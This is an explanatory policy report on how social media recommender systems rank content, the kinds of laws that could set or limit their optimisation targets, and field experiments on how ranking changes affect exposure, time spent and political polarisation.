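# Setting by law what recommender systems optimise, and enforcing it

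## What does a recommender system optimise, and how can its target be changed?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or adverts, for each user. Recommender systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X, and suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. Each is built to maximise or minimise a quantity called its ranking objective. On social media, that quantity is mostly a forecast of engagement, meaning actions such as watching, liking, commenting on or sharing an item. For most of the history of social media, governments left the choice of objective to the companies.

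The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks that arise from the design of their recommender systems, and the European Commission is now using it against TikTok's "For You" feed. In this report, an optimisation mandate is any legal rule that sets or limits what a recommender system optimises, whether the rule addresses the system's objective, its inputs, its results, how it is built or the controls it gives users. Judging such a rule requires knowing which parts of the system a company can change and what happens when it does.

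### From a thousand posts to a feed

Facebook's News Feed selects from more than 1,000 posts per user per day on average, according to a company engineering post (Facebook, 2021). The software first gathers what the user's friends, groups and pages have posted since the last login, plus some older posts the user hasn't seen. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Larger neural networks then predict how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it or respond in other ways. The system combines these predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. A last pass adjusts the mix, for instance to avoid showing many videos in a row.

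X works in much the same way. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the code that X released in 2025 and describe a pool of about 1,700 candidate posts, drawn both from accounts the user follows and from accounts they don't. A model predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each post. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours, and the system then inserts adverts. Some multipliers adjust a post's score after the model has made its predictions. With the default values in the code, a reply from an account the user doesn't follow has its score multiplied by 0.75 for being a reply and by 0.75 again for coming from that account, which leaves 0.5625 of the original score. X may use other values on the live platform.

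Recommender systems base their predictions on how similar users behaved towards similar posts, as Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. Individual predictions are still poor. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they are shown, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The systems are much better at predicting what will hold the attention of a large audience or a particular niche.

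### The score

The usual score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. Facebook has published this form for News Feed. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives it for Instagram, where Meta's engineers call it a value model. The notes to X's latest code release (2026) list predictions for likes, replies, reposts and "dwell" (time spent on a post), as well as for "not interested", block, mute and report. Actions such as blocking have negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower.

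This example uses invented numbers for three posts and four actions. The original weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a comment, 1 for staying on the post longer than 30 seconds and −5 for pressing "not interested".

| Post | Like | Comment | Stay over 30 s | "Not interested" | Score, original weights | Score, viewing weight raised to 5 | Score, "not interested" weight at −15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
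| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Political quarrel | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.30 | 2.90 | 0.50 |
| Cooking video | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 3.15 | 0.55 |

Under the original weights, the quarrel ranks first because of its comments, with a score of 0.10 + 1.20 + 0.40 − 0.40 = 1.30. The photo is second and the cooking video last. Changing a weight can reorder the posts even though the posts and the predictions stay the same. Raising only the weight on viewing time, from 1 to 5, moves the cooking video to first place and the photo to last. Tripling only the original penalty for "not interested" moves the quarrel from first place to last.

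Only the ratios between a ranking model's weights matter, since doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged. A large weight on a rare action may also add little to a post's score, because the system multiplies the weight by the small probability that the user will take that action. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that Twitter (now X) published weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. A reply therefore had 27 times the weight of a like, but the two contribute equally to the score of a post that the user is 27 times as likely to like as to reply to.

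The same weight can also affect different people's rankings differently. Chen and colleagues found that Instagram's prediction of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's past rate of liking. For someone who likes nearly everything, the like term is large on every post and may make up more of the score than the engineers intended. Their solution keeps the raw prediction and adds a second term, with its own weight, for how far the prediction exceeds what would be expected from the viewer, the item or the request alone.

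Adding a term of this sort is a configuration change, which Meta can ship or reverse within hours. A company could presumably comply with an order about weights within a day, and stop complying just as quickly. Working out what the change does takes longer, because the weights interact and Meta evaluates each new term in a live experiment.

### What "the target" can mean

In the example, the four actions are the signals, the numbers attached to them are the weights, and the weighted sum is the ranking objective. A constraint is a limit the system must meet while optimising that objective. Suppose a rule kept any post with more than a 5% chance of "not interested" out of first place. Under the original weights, the photo would then lead the feed, even though the quarrel would still have the highest score. X's 48-hour limit is also a constraint, because it applies to a post regardless of its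 predicted engagement.

Companies also have targets above the ranking formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, separates four levels at which a platform might be said to maximise something. The top level consists of goals for a team or the whole company, such as revenue or daily users. The second consists of goals that teams measure over six to twelve months with a holdout experiment, which keeps a random group of users on a different version of the system and compares results. The third consists of measures used to decide whether to launch a feature, usually after a test of one or two weeks. The ranking formula is the lowest level.

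A ranking formula can have a different target from the measures used to judge changes to it. Instagram's engineers tune the formula's weights against a few headline measures, and Chen and colleagues report the success of their launches in sessions and daily active users. *NEXT* (2026), which describes a new recommendation method tested on a video platform of about 100 million users, reports a 0.53% gain in watch time as a main result, with no significant worsening in negative feedback, safety or speed. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a method built on users' questionnaire answers, but even its trial measured retention and time in the app alongside satisfaction. If a law fixed the weight on viewing time but let managers approve releases by time in the app, engineers would still have good reason to increase that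 time through another signal.

### Signals and proxies

Viewing time is an implicit signal, meaning that the system infers a preference the user hasn't stated. A survey answer or a press of "not interested" is an explicit signal. Likes and comments fit neither category neatly. Cunningham and colleagues class a like as engagement rather than a user control, partly because other people can see it.

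Implicit signals are much more plentiful than explicit ones. Narayanan recounts that YouTube's researchers gave this as their reason in 2016 for training on completed views rather than thumbs-up or surveys. At most platforms in the 2024 workshop, only a few per cent of users used ranking controls other than "follow". Surveys reach a small random sample, which avoids the bias towards heavy users, but the platform has to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and the real answers.

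The drawback of relying on behaviour, according to Narayanan, is that it captures automatic reactions better than considered ones. A user may swipe past a doctor's advice on flu jabs and linger on an angry video that they later regret watching. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, his second essay for the Knight Institute, Narayanan welcomed the apparent absence of any prediction of dwell time from the formula Twitter published in 2023. X's 2026 list of predictions includes dwell time, but the production weights are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much it counts.

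All of these signals are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. A company wants revenue and users who come back next year, and a user presumably wants time well spent. The software can't observe these outcomes when it picks the next post, but it can observe clicks. Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, argues that no proxy will ever be identical to what it represents. In her view, developers can find better proxies, but only if they also attend to the commercial incentives that shape the choice.

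The standard warning about optimising a measure is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a post's engagement equals its value to the user plus an error that varies from post to post. Across all posts, higher engagement still goes with higher value, but if a system picks the top ten out of a thousand, a disproportionate number will have large positive errors. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, fits this pattern: among the 1–2% of posts with the widest reach, users rated a larger share than average "bad for the world" and a smaller share "good for the world".

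Creators adapt to what a recommender rewards. Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by clicks, and creators responded with misleading and sexualised thumbnails. YouTube then moved to a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention later rose. Measures of viewing can also mislead. According to *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), the existing ranking model at YouTube Shorts often inflated its results by favouring short videos, which people finish more often whether or not they enjoy them more.

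Engagement has some value as a proxy. Several platforms at the workshop had kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent less time on the service and returned less often. It is harder to test for effects that engagement doesn't capture. Experiments that compare two groups of users assume that the treatment of one group does not affect the other, but Narayanan points out that damage to an election, for example, would affect both.

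### Facebook's change of target in 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rebuild its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri (2018), who ran News Feed at the time, described the aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* as a feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research on well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

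Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported another motive for the overhaul in The Wall Street Journal. According to internal documents, comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared users might eventually drift away. The new formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. It multiplied these points according to how close the two people were. Emoji reactions had been worth five points since 2017, before the overhaul, according to Merrill and Oremus (2021) in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*.

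The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Time on the platform fell, as predicted, comments declined more slowly, and daily use mostly improved in tests that August. Content from close connections was also more trustworthy, according to one memo. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many thought their feeds had got worse. Researchers at the company later wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". One Polish political party's social media team told them that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new formula.

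The formula's contribution to this is uncertain. The parties were describing their own conduct, and BuzzFeed, whose chief executive complained to Facebook that the ranking favoured divisive posts, had lost traffic from the change. A Facebook spokesman answered that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. The randomised evidence also shows less harm than the memos described. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group, and a test in which the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5%. These results are evidence against both the promised gain in well-being and a large loss. They are weak evidence about the Polish complaint, because users in both groups would see the posts of a party that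 became nastier to suit the formula.

Facebook's staff proposed fixes, including removing a boost for posts that the system expected to travel down long chains of reshares. Early tests on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. After briefing Zuckerberg, a team leader wrote that he was open to testing it more widely, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the new target. Facebook also cut the weight on a reshare to 1.5 that year and left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this second fix backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, but the leaked documents mostly end before anyone could have measured the effect.

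## What would a law prescribe: the objective, the inputs, the results, the process or the user's choice?

A legislature can use five kinds of rule to change what a recommender system does. It can prescribe the ranking objective, restrict the data and weights used to rank items, or limit a measured result, such as how often teenagers see a certain kind of video. It can also leave the design to the company but require the company to assess and reduce risks, or it can give users control of their own feeds. Proposals often combine several of these.

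The differences between these five options are easier to see with one example of harm, in which a teenager feels bad about her body and her feed keeps showing her weight-loss videos. Reuters' *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* (2025) describes an internal Meta study of something similar, which compared teenagers who said Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies with those who did not. "Eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers in the first group saw and 3.3% of what the others saw, according to tech360.tv's *Internal Meta Research Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content*. The researchers stressed that this did not prove Instagram was making anyone feel worse. Teenagers who already feel bad about their bodies may also seek out such posts.

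### One formula

Rules on the objective, the inputs and the results change different parts of the same problem:

choose F to maximise w₁p₁(F, D) + w₂p₂(F, D) + … + wₙpₙ(F, D), subject to h(F) ≤ c

F stands for the feeds a group of users will see. D is the data the system may use, such as viewing history or survey answers. Each p is the number of times the system expects those users to take one action, such as liking or commenting, if they see F. Each w is the weight on that action, so the sum is the ranking score added up over whole feeds. The function h measures a harm, such as the percentage of posts that promote weight loss, and "subject to" means that h must not exceed c, the highest level the law allows.

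A law that prescribes the objective specifies what the sum must measure. An input rule removes something from D or limits one of the weights. A limit on results sets h and c and leaves the rest to the company.

A law could also require platforms to subtract the harm from the score instead of capping the harm. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) uses such a formula, rewarding engagement and penalising polarisation, with weights that "encode the platform's normative choices". Under a penalty, a weight-loss video still reaches the teenager if it is engaging enough, whereas a cap applies however engaging the videos are.

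### Prescribing the objective: "Better Feeds"

The most detailed proposal for a new objective is in *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), by a working group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology-policy centre. *Better Feeds* recommends that platforms optimise for "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". Platforms could estimate this from settings, surveys or quality ratings that users select. In the United States, platforms would have to offer adults such a feed and make it the default for minors. Elsewhere, if the law permits, it would be everyone's default. A platform that knew too little about what minors value would have to give them a non-personalised feed.

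The group would have platforms test the results with holdout experiments lasting at least 12 months. Each year a platform would freeze the design for a new set of users and publish how they compared with other users on retention, survey answers and measures of harm. An independent auditor would check the experiment, since a company could make its new design look good by neglecting the frozen one. Platforms would also disclose the metrics they use to judge product teams, which would show whether managers were still rewarding teams for increasing time in the app.

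The Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would write these ideas into law. Any feed that uses personal data would have to "maximize one or more long-term user value metrics" by default, for adults as well as minors. The metrics would have to reflect what users tell the platform, or predictions from survey answers. Likes, comments and viewing time would not count. By April 2026 the bill had not moved beyond committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI’s Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines* reports that similar bills appeared in both chambers in Minnesota, and that some of the provisions appeared in Alabama.

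Under such a rule, Instagram might rank the teenager's feed by her predicted answer to "Was this worth your time?" Weight-loss videos would rank lower if users like her tended to say no. A regulator would need to see the metric, the survey data and the settings that implement the metric. But the videos would stay if she said she wanted them, and a teenager with an eating disorder may well say so. Moehring and colleagues would let platforms draw on public-health guidance about minors, but the Illinois definition mentions only users' expressed preferences.

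The main problem with "Better Feeds" is that each company picks its own measure of value. The paper allows this so that platforms can find different methods, and it lists daily active use as a possible measure. A feed that a teenager can't stop using would score well on that measure. The Illinois bill excludes daily active use, but a company could still choose the survey question that suited it best.

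Holdout experiments only partly solve this. They compare this year's design with last year's, so a bad feed that had become slightly less bad would look like a success. The proposal would also let platforms give both groups of users any urgent fix for harms such as worsening eating disorders, which is humane but means the experiment couldn't show whether the fix worked.

### Restricting the inputs: Panoptykon's proposals

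An input rule would stop the system from learning from the teenager's viewing. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on minors take this approach. Under the guidelines, platforms should prioritise explicit signals and use implicit ones only in the child's best interests, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025).

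A rule limiting the use of viewing time needs careful drafting, because viewing time can enter the ranking formula twice: past viewing is part of the data, and future viewing is one of the actions the system predicts. If the law bans only the data, the system can still predict viewing time from a user's likes and follows, and maximise it. Banning only the prediction would still let the system use her viewing history to work out what she will comment on. If the law instead caps the weight on predicted viewing, it would have to set the cap relative to the other weights. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a company told to keep that weight below 1 could divide all its weights by ten and carry on as before.

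To check compliance, a regulator would need to know which data reach the model and what the model is trained to predict. It could also run pairs of test accounts that state the same interests but linger on different videos. If the system ignored viewing time, that difference should not make their feeds diverge.

Katarzyna Szymielewicz of Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights foundation, drafted a broader package of proposals for People vs. Big Tech. The 2024 briefing, *Safe by Default*, calls on the largest platforms to turn off behavioural profiling by default. The default feed would use only interests that users have declared for the purpose and feedback such as "show me less". It would favour relevant posts, credible sources and, through a method called bridging, posts that very different kinds of users approve of. Users would also get sliders to set goals for the feed, a reset button, a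 "hard stop" for unwanted categories and access to feeds run by third parties. Platforms would remove autoplay and infinite scroll, and would prompt people to think before they share.

The system would no longer take the teenager's lingering on a weight-loss video as a reason to show her more, and the hard stop would let her remove the whole category. Bridging might not help, since weight-loss videos can appeal to people who otherwise disagree.

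Szymielewicz argues in *Reclaiming the Algorithm* that the DSA already offers grounds for much of this. A platform may be engaging in manipulation under Article 25 if it systematically optimises for impulsive behaviour and gives users no meaningful way to state considered preferences. The duty to reduce systemic risks also covers changes to ranking.

The preference for credible sources is the part of the package most open to objection. Someone has to decide which sources qualify, and a government that sets the criteria gains influence over what people read. R Street's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (2025) warns that too much regulation of algorithmic curation "invites government control over the free flow of information". Szymielewicz accepts that open, contestable criteria for quality are hard to establish.

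Turning off profiling doesn't raise that problem, but it may make feeds worse. Moehring and colleagues count long viewing among the more deliberate signals, though its meaning can be ambiguous. A ban on all behavioural data would therefore discard some useful information. Panoptykon's default feed could still personalise from declared interests, but it would have little information about users who never declare any.

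### Limiting a measured result

*Accountability Infrastructure* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023) takes its model from public health. Companies could maximise whatever they liked until they meaningfully affected the health of a population, and a constraint would then apply. The paper suggests that an agency should set targets and carry out inspections. The agency's metrics would have to be usable during product development, measure a specific outcome for a defined group, and allow comparison between products. Lubin and Gilbert would start with mental health and social trust, where they see the broadest agreement. Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department over housing adverts also sets numerical limits on results, but those limits concern discrimination.

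Suppose a law capped "eating disorder adjacent" posts at 5% of what teenagers see. In Meta's study, these posts made up 10.5% of what the affected teenagers saw and 3.3% of what the others saw. The effect of the cap depends on whose feeds the regulator counts. If one teenager in ten belonged to the affected group, the average for all teenagers would be 4.0% (0.1 × 10.5 + 0.9 × 3.3), and Instagram would meet a limit on that average without changing anything.

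Lubin and Gilbert want metrics for particular groups because averages can hide harm of this sort. But to apply the cap only to the affected group, the company would have to know which teenagers feel bad about their bodies, and that information is sensitive. A cap on every teenager's feed wouldn't require it. The regulator would then need a sample of what individual teenagers saw and an agreed way to label it, but not the weights.

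The labels are a serious difficulty. Meta's category included posts with "prominent display" of chest, buttocks or thighs as well as posts about disordered eating. A company could meet the cap by hiding swimwear photos, and an inaccurate classifier might also demote advice on recovery. In the United States, a rule that names a type of content also faces legal obstacles. According to Public Knowledge's *A Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation, Part III*, the First Amendment and Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts, probably bar claims about product design that depend on specific types of harmful content.

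A regulator could measure the teenagers' mental health instead of labelling posts. That is closer to what the law is meant to protect, but school, family and other apps affect it too. Lubin and Gilbert would address this by building randomised trials into product development, so that a company can compare the health of users who get a new design with that of users who don't.

Any limit would also have to stay in force. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary well-being campaign changed what users saw, and the recommender learned from their responses. The evidence suggests that it then matched content to users more closely and raised engagement, the opposite of what the campaign intended. The experiment did not measure well-being directly, so users may not have been worse off. Still, if a regulator ordered fewer weight-loss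 videos for a month, the recommender might learn from users' responses and target them more accurately afterwards.

### Requiring a process

The DSA's duty to assess and reduce risks, which is backed by independent audits, does not prescribe any part of the recommender's formula. Instagram would have to check whether it was concentrating weight-loss videos on vulnerable teenagers, choose a remedy and show that the remedy worked. A regulator would have to examine the assessment and the data behind it.

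Maximilian Gahntz and Claire Pershan, in Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023), welcomed the DSA's attention to design but warned that much would depend on later guidance. People vs. Big Tech tried to make the duty more concrete with a checklist for auditors, which covers six ways ranking may create risks, such as rewarding users who provoke the strongest reactions.

A company that identifies its own risks can leave out the ones it would rather not fix. Szymielewicz writes that the first assessments under the DSA relied heavily on recycled material, focused on content moderation and made unsubstantiated claims about remedies. If Instagram's assessment listed its rules on banned posts but never compared what different teenagers saw, the regulator would learn little about the feed.

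### Letting users choose the data

The DSA also gives users of the largest platforms the option of a feed without profiling, and some US states have passed limits on personalised feeds for minors. Gahntz and Pershan would prefer finer controls over which data are used for recommendations.

*A Policy Proposal*, a post on the discussion site GreaterWrong, outlines a law that would let users choose which categories of data go into each feed and would set a minimum level of detail for the categories. A user might let Facebook use their location to suggest groups but not to select adverts. The system could still use anything it inferred from the remaining data, such as a guess at someone's income based on their location.

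That exception would undo much of the control. If the teenager withheld her viewing history, the system could still infer her interest in weight loss from the accounts she follows. She would also have to find the setting, because the post's author leans towards keeping the company's preferred options as the default. The European Commission (2025) cites evidence that users tend not to change defaults. Making everyone choose instead would repeat the experience of cookie banners, as commenters on the post pointed out. They also raised the cost to small organisations of complying with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and the author conceded that the post had not justified the regulatory cost.

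Control over topics would help the teenager more directly. A 2024 Minnesota bill would have required algorithms to follow users' stated content preferences. Robert Singleton of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that vague wording would lead platforms to remove too much (Minnesota Legislature, *Commerce panel OKs bill proposing to 'put some guardrails' on social media*, 2024). Moehring and colleagues describe the law that Minnesota eventually passed as a disclosure requirement. A regulator could test a topic control quite cheaply by blocking weight-loss videos on test accounts and counting how many still appeared. The control would not help a teenager who didn't want to block those videos.

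### How the five forms compare

| What the law sets | Precision | Ease of checking | Room for innovation | Risk of obsolescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Low if the company chooses the metric | Hard: requires internal settings and survey data | Wide | Low |
| Inputs | High for the data named, uncertain for the harm | Moderate: requires access to data flows | Narrow | High |
| Result | High if the law defines the harm and the group | Moderate: requires samples of feeds and reliable labels | Wide | Low for the method, higher for the labels |
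| Process | Low | Easy to confirm a report exists, hard to judge it | Wide | Low |
| User's choice | High for people who use the controls | Fairly easy for topic controls, harder for data controls | Moderate | Moderate |

Rules about weights are likely to become outdated soonest. Moehring and colleagues describe systems in which a neural network produces the score, having learned what to recommend from values the company assigns to users' past actions. Such a system may have no fixed weight on viewing time for a law to cap, so the rule would have to address the values in the training data instead. A limit on what teenagers see would still apply to such a system.

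A cap on weight-loss videos in each teenager's feed would give a regulator the clearest test, provided that the videos are labelled accurately. A cap suits compulsive use less well, because two people can spend three hours on an app and only one regret it. Survey-based objectives and user controls have an advantage there because they draw on users' own judgement. A legislature would need measurements to choose a sensible cap, and a process duty could require companies to produce them. The figures of 10.5% and 3.3% came from Meta's own research, which the public learned about only because Reuters obtained an internal document.

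## Does changing the ranking target reduce harm?

A law that changes what a feed optimises will reduce harm only if people are better off with the new feed. Researchers have tested this by randomly giving users different feeds, mostly in the United States around the 2020 and 2024 elections. New rankings reliably changed what people saw and often changed how long they stayed, sometimes increasing it. Effects on political attitudes were small or absent, and none of these experiments found a gain in general wellbeing.

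Evidence that a ranking change has one effect is weak evidence that it has another. A feed with fewer angry posts may not make its readers less hostile to the other party, and people who spend less time on an app may be no happier.

### What people see

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). For each of 806 users, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, judging, for example, how angry each tweet's author seemed and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

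The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that difference would move the average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets were also more hostile to political opponents, and users felt worse about the other side after reading them. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

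Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's tweets by whether the user wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A law that made platforms rank by survey answers, as the Illinois bill would, might therefore show people fewer attacks on their own party but about as many on the other.

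Changing the ranking method to break ties in favour of less hostile tweets sharply reduced hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. Both versions of the method chose from only about 20 tweets per user, half of them picked for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidate posts might get different results.

A chronological feed is the simplest alternative, and its effects on content are mixed. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave chronological feeds to a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. They found that these users saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Cunningham and colleagues put the increase in untrustworthy content at 70% on Facebook and 20% on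 Instagram. The companies' normal ranking used signals of quality as well as predictions of engagement, and the chronological feed removed both, as would a rule that simply switched off the algorithm.

X's algorithm also changes the political mix of posts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) captured the first 100 posts in both the algorithmic and chronological feeds of several hundred American users in summer 2023. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists 27% more often. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by 20% and that of liberal posts by 3%. X can change its algorithm at any time, so these figures may not describe the current feed.

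Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders supply their own feeds, so researchers could build the algorithms themselves. William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University's business school, led an eight-week experiment there with 2,000 American partisans around the 2024 election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that a feed ranked by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. Readers of another feed, which reduced the influence of extreme and unusually prolific users, saw less toxic content than readers of the engagement feed.

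Brady stresses in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* that the team was not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". The university's account is less clear on this point, because it lists making toxic posts less likely as one of the design's features.

### How long people stay

People use social media less when their feeds are chronological. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the 2020 experiment, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users in a group that the company had kept on chronological feeds since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), the economist Tom Cunningham writes that platforms rank by engagement because it increases retention.

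Changing the target has much smaller drawbacks than abandoning prediction. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, academics competed to design rankings that might improve relations between political groups. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested three winning entries and two rankings of their own in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The experiment involved 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension altered their feeds, except in a control group. Two of the rankings promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added news from credible outlets, posts that defied party stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

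Averaged over the five rankings, daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. Time on X could not have risen if X's own ranking had already maximised it. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best one for business. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

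Platforms may find it harder to give up hostile posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a similar extension to move hostile partisan posts down some people's X feeds and add more of them to other people's. Their manuscript reported no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. But according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the version published in *Science* in 2025 reported that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, though they engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they did see.

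How much engagement a company loses by ranking for quality also depends on when it measures the loss. Facebook once removed several quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with posts viewed up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of users whose ranking hadn't changed.

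A typical launch test of a week or two would have made both quality measures look like failures. The 12-month experiments proposed in "Better Feeds" would have been long enough to show YouTube's recovery, but might still have been too short to show Facebook's.

Ranking by survey answers is the other main alternative to ranking by engagement. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were already using surveys about individual posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would say they were "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Later it added a prediction of which posts users would dismiss by pressing the X in the corner, and this reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%.

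The workshop found no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys also helps retention. Some has appeared since. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes a survey measure that predicted next-day return better than engagement signals or other surveys did. In a 14-day trial on a social media platform, adding the measure to the ranking improved engagement, retention and content quality, according to the published version. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) also reports better recommendations and greater satisfaction after the company used large-scale surveys to rank short videos.

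These results suggest that a platform can act on what users tell it without losing them. They are weaker evidence about harm, since compulsive users also come back. The effect on revenue is harder to judge because Cunningham and colleagues report figures for time and activity but not revenue, and time spent is only a rough guide to what advertisers will pay.

Users' reactions to the altered feeds were mixed. Northwestern University reports that after the election, Bluesky users with the less extreme feed enjoyed the platform more than those with the engagement feed. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by contrast, an index of users' experiences worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from two feeds, one that added news and one that added posts that defied stereotypes. Both inserted material from accounts people didn't follow, and may have displaced posts they valued.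 The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage did not significantly worsen people's experience.

### Political attitudes

Most of these experiments measured affective polarisation, which is hostility between supporters of opposing parties. A common measure is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
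|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm turned on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile partisan posts on X | 7 days | With fewer, 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party; with more, 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X | Up to 6 months | Gap between ratings of own party and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |

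The two experiments that reduced polarisation targeted particular kinds of content, whereas a chronological feed removes some divisive posts and adds others. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Participants in the reduced-exposure group saw 91% less of this material than their control group. They also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this emotional difference had disappeared by the final survey.

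Piccardi and colleagues equate the two-degree change with about three years of rising polarisation in the United States. This comparison suggests a more lasting change than the evidence supports, because they surveyed people the day after a week-long treatment. All 1,256 participants were also partisans with a fair amount of politics in their feeds, and the experiment took place in the summer of a presidential election, just after an assassination attempt on Donald Trump.

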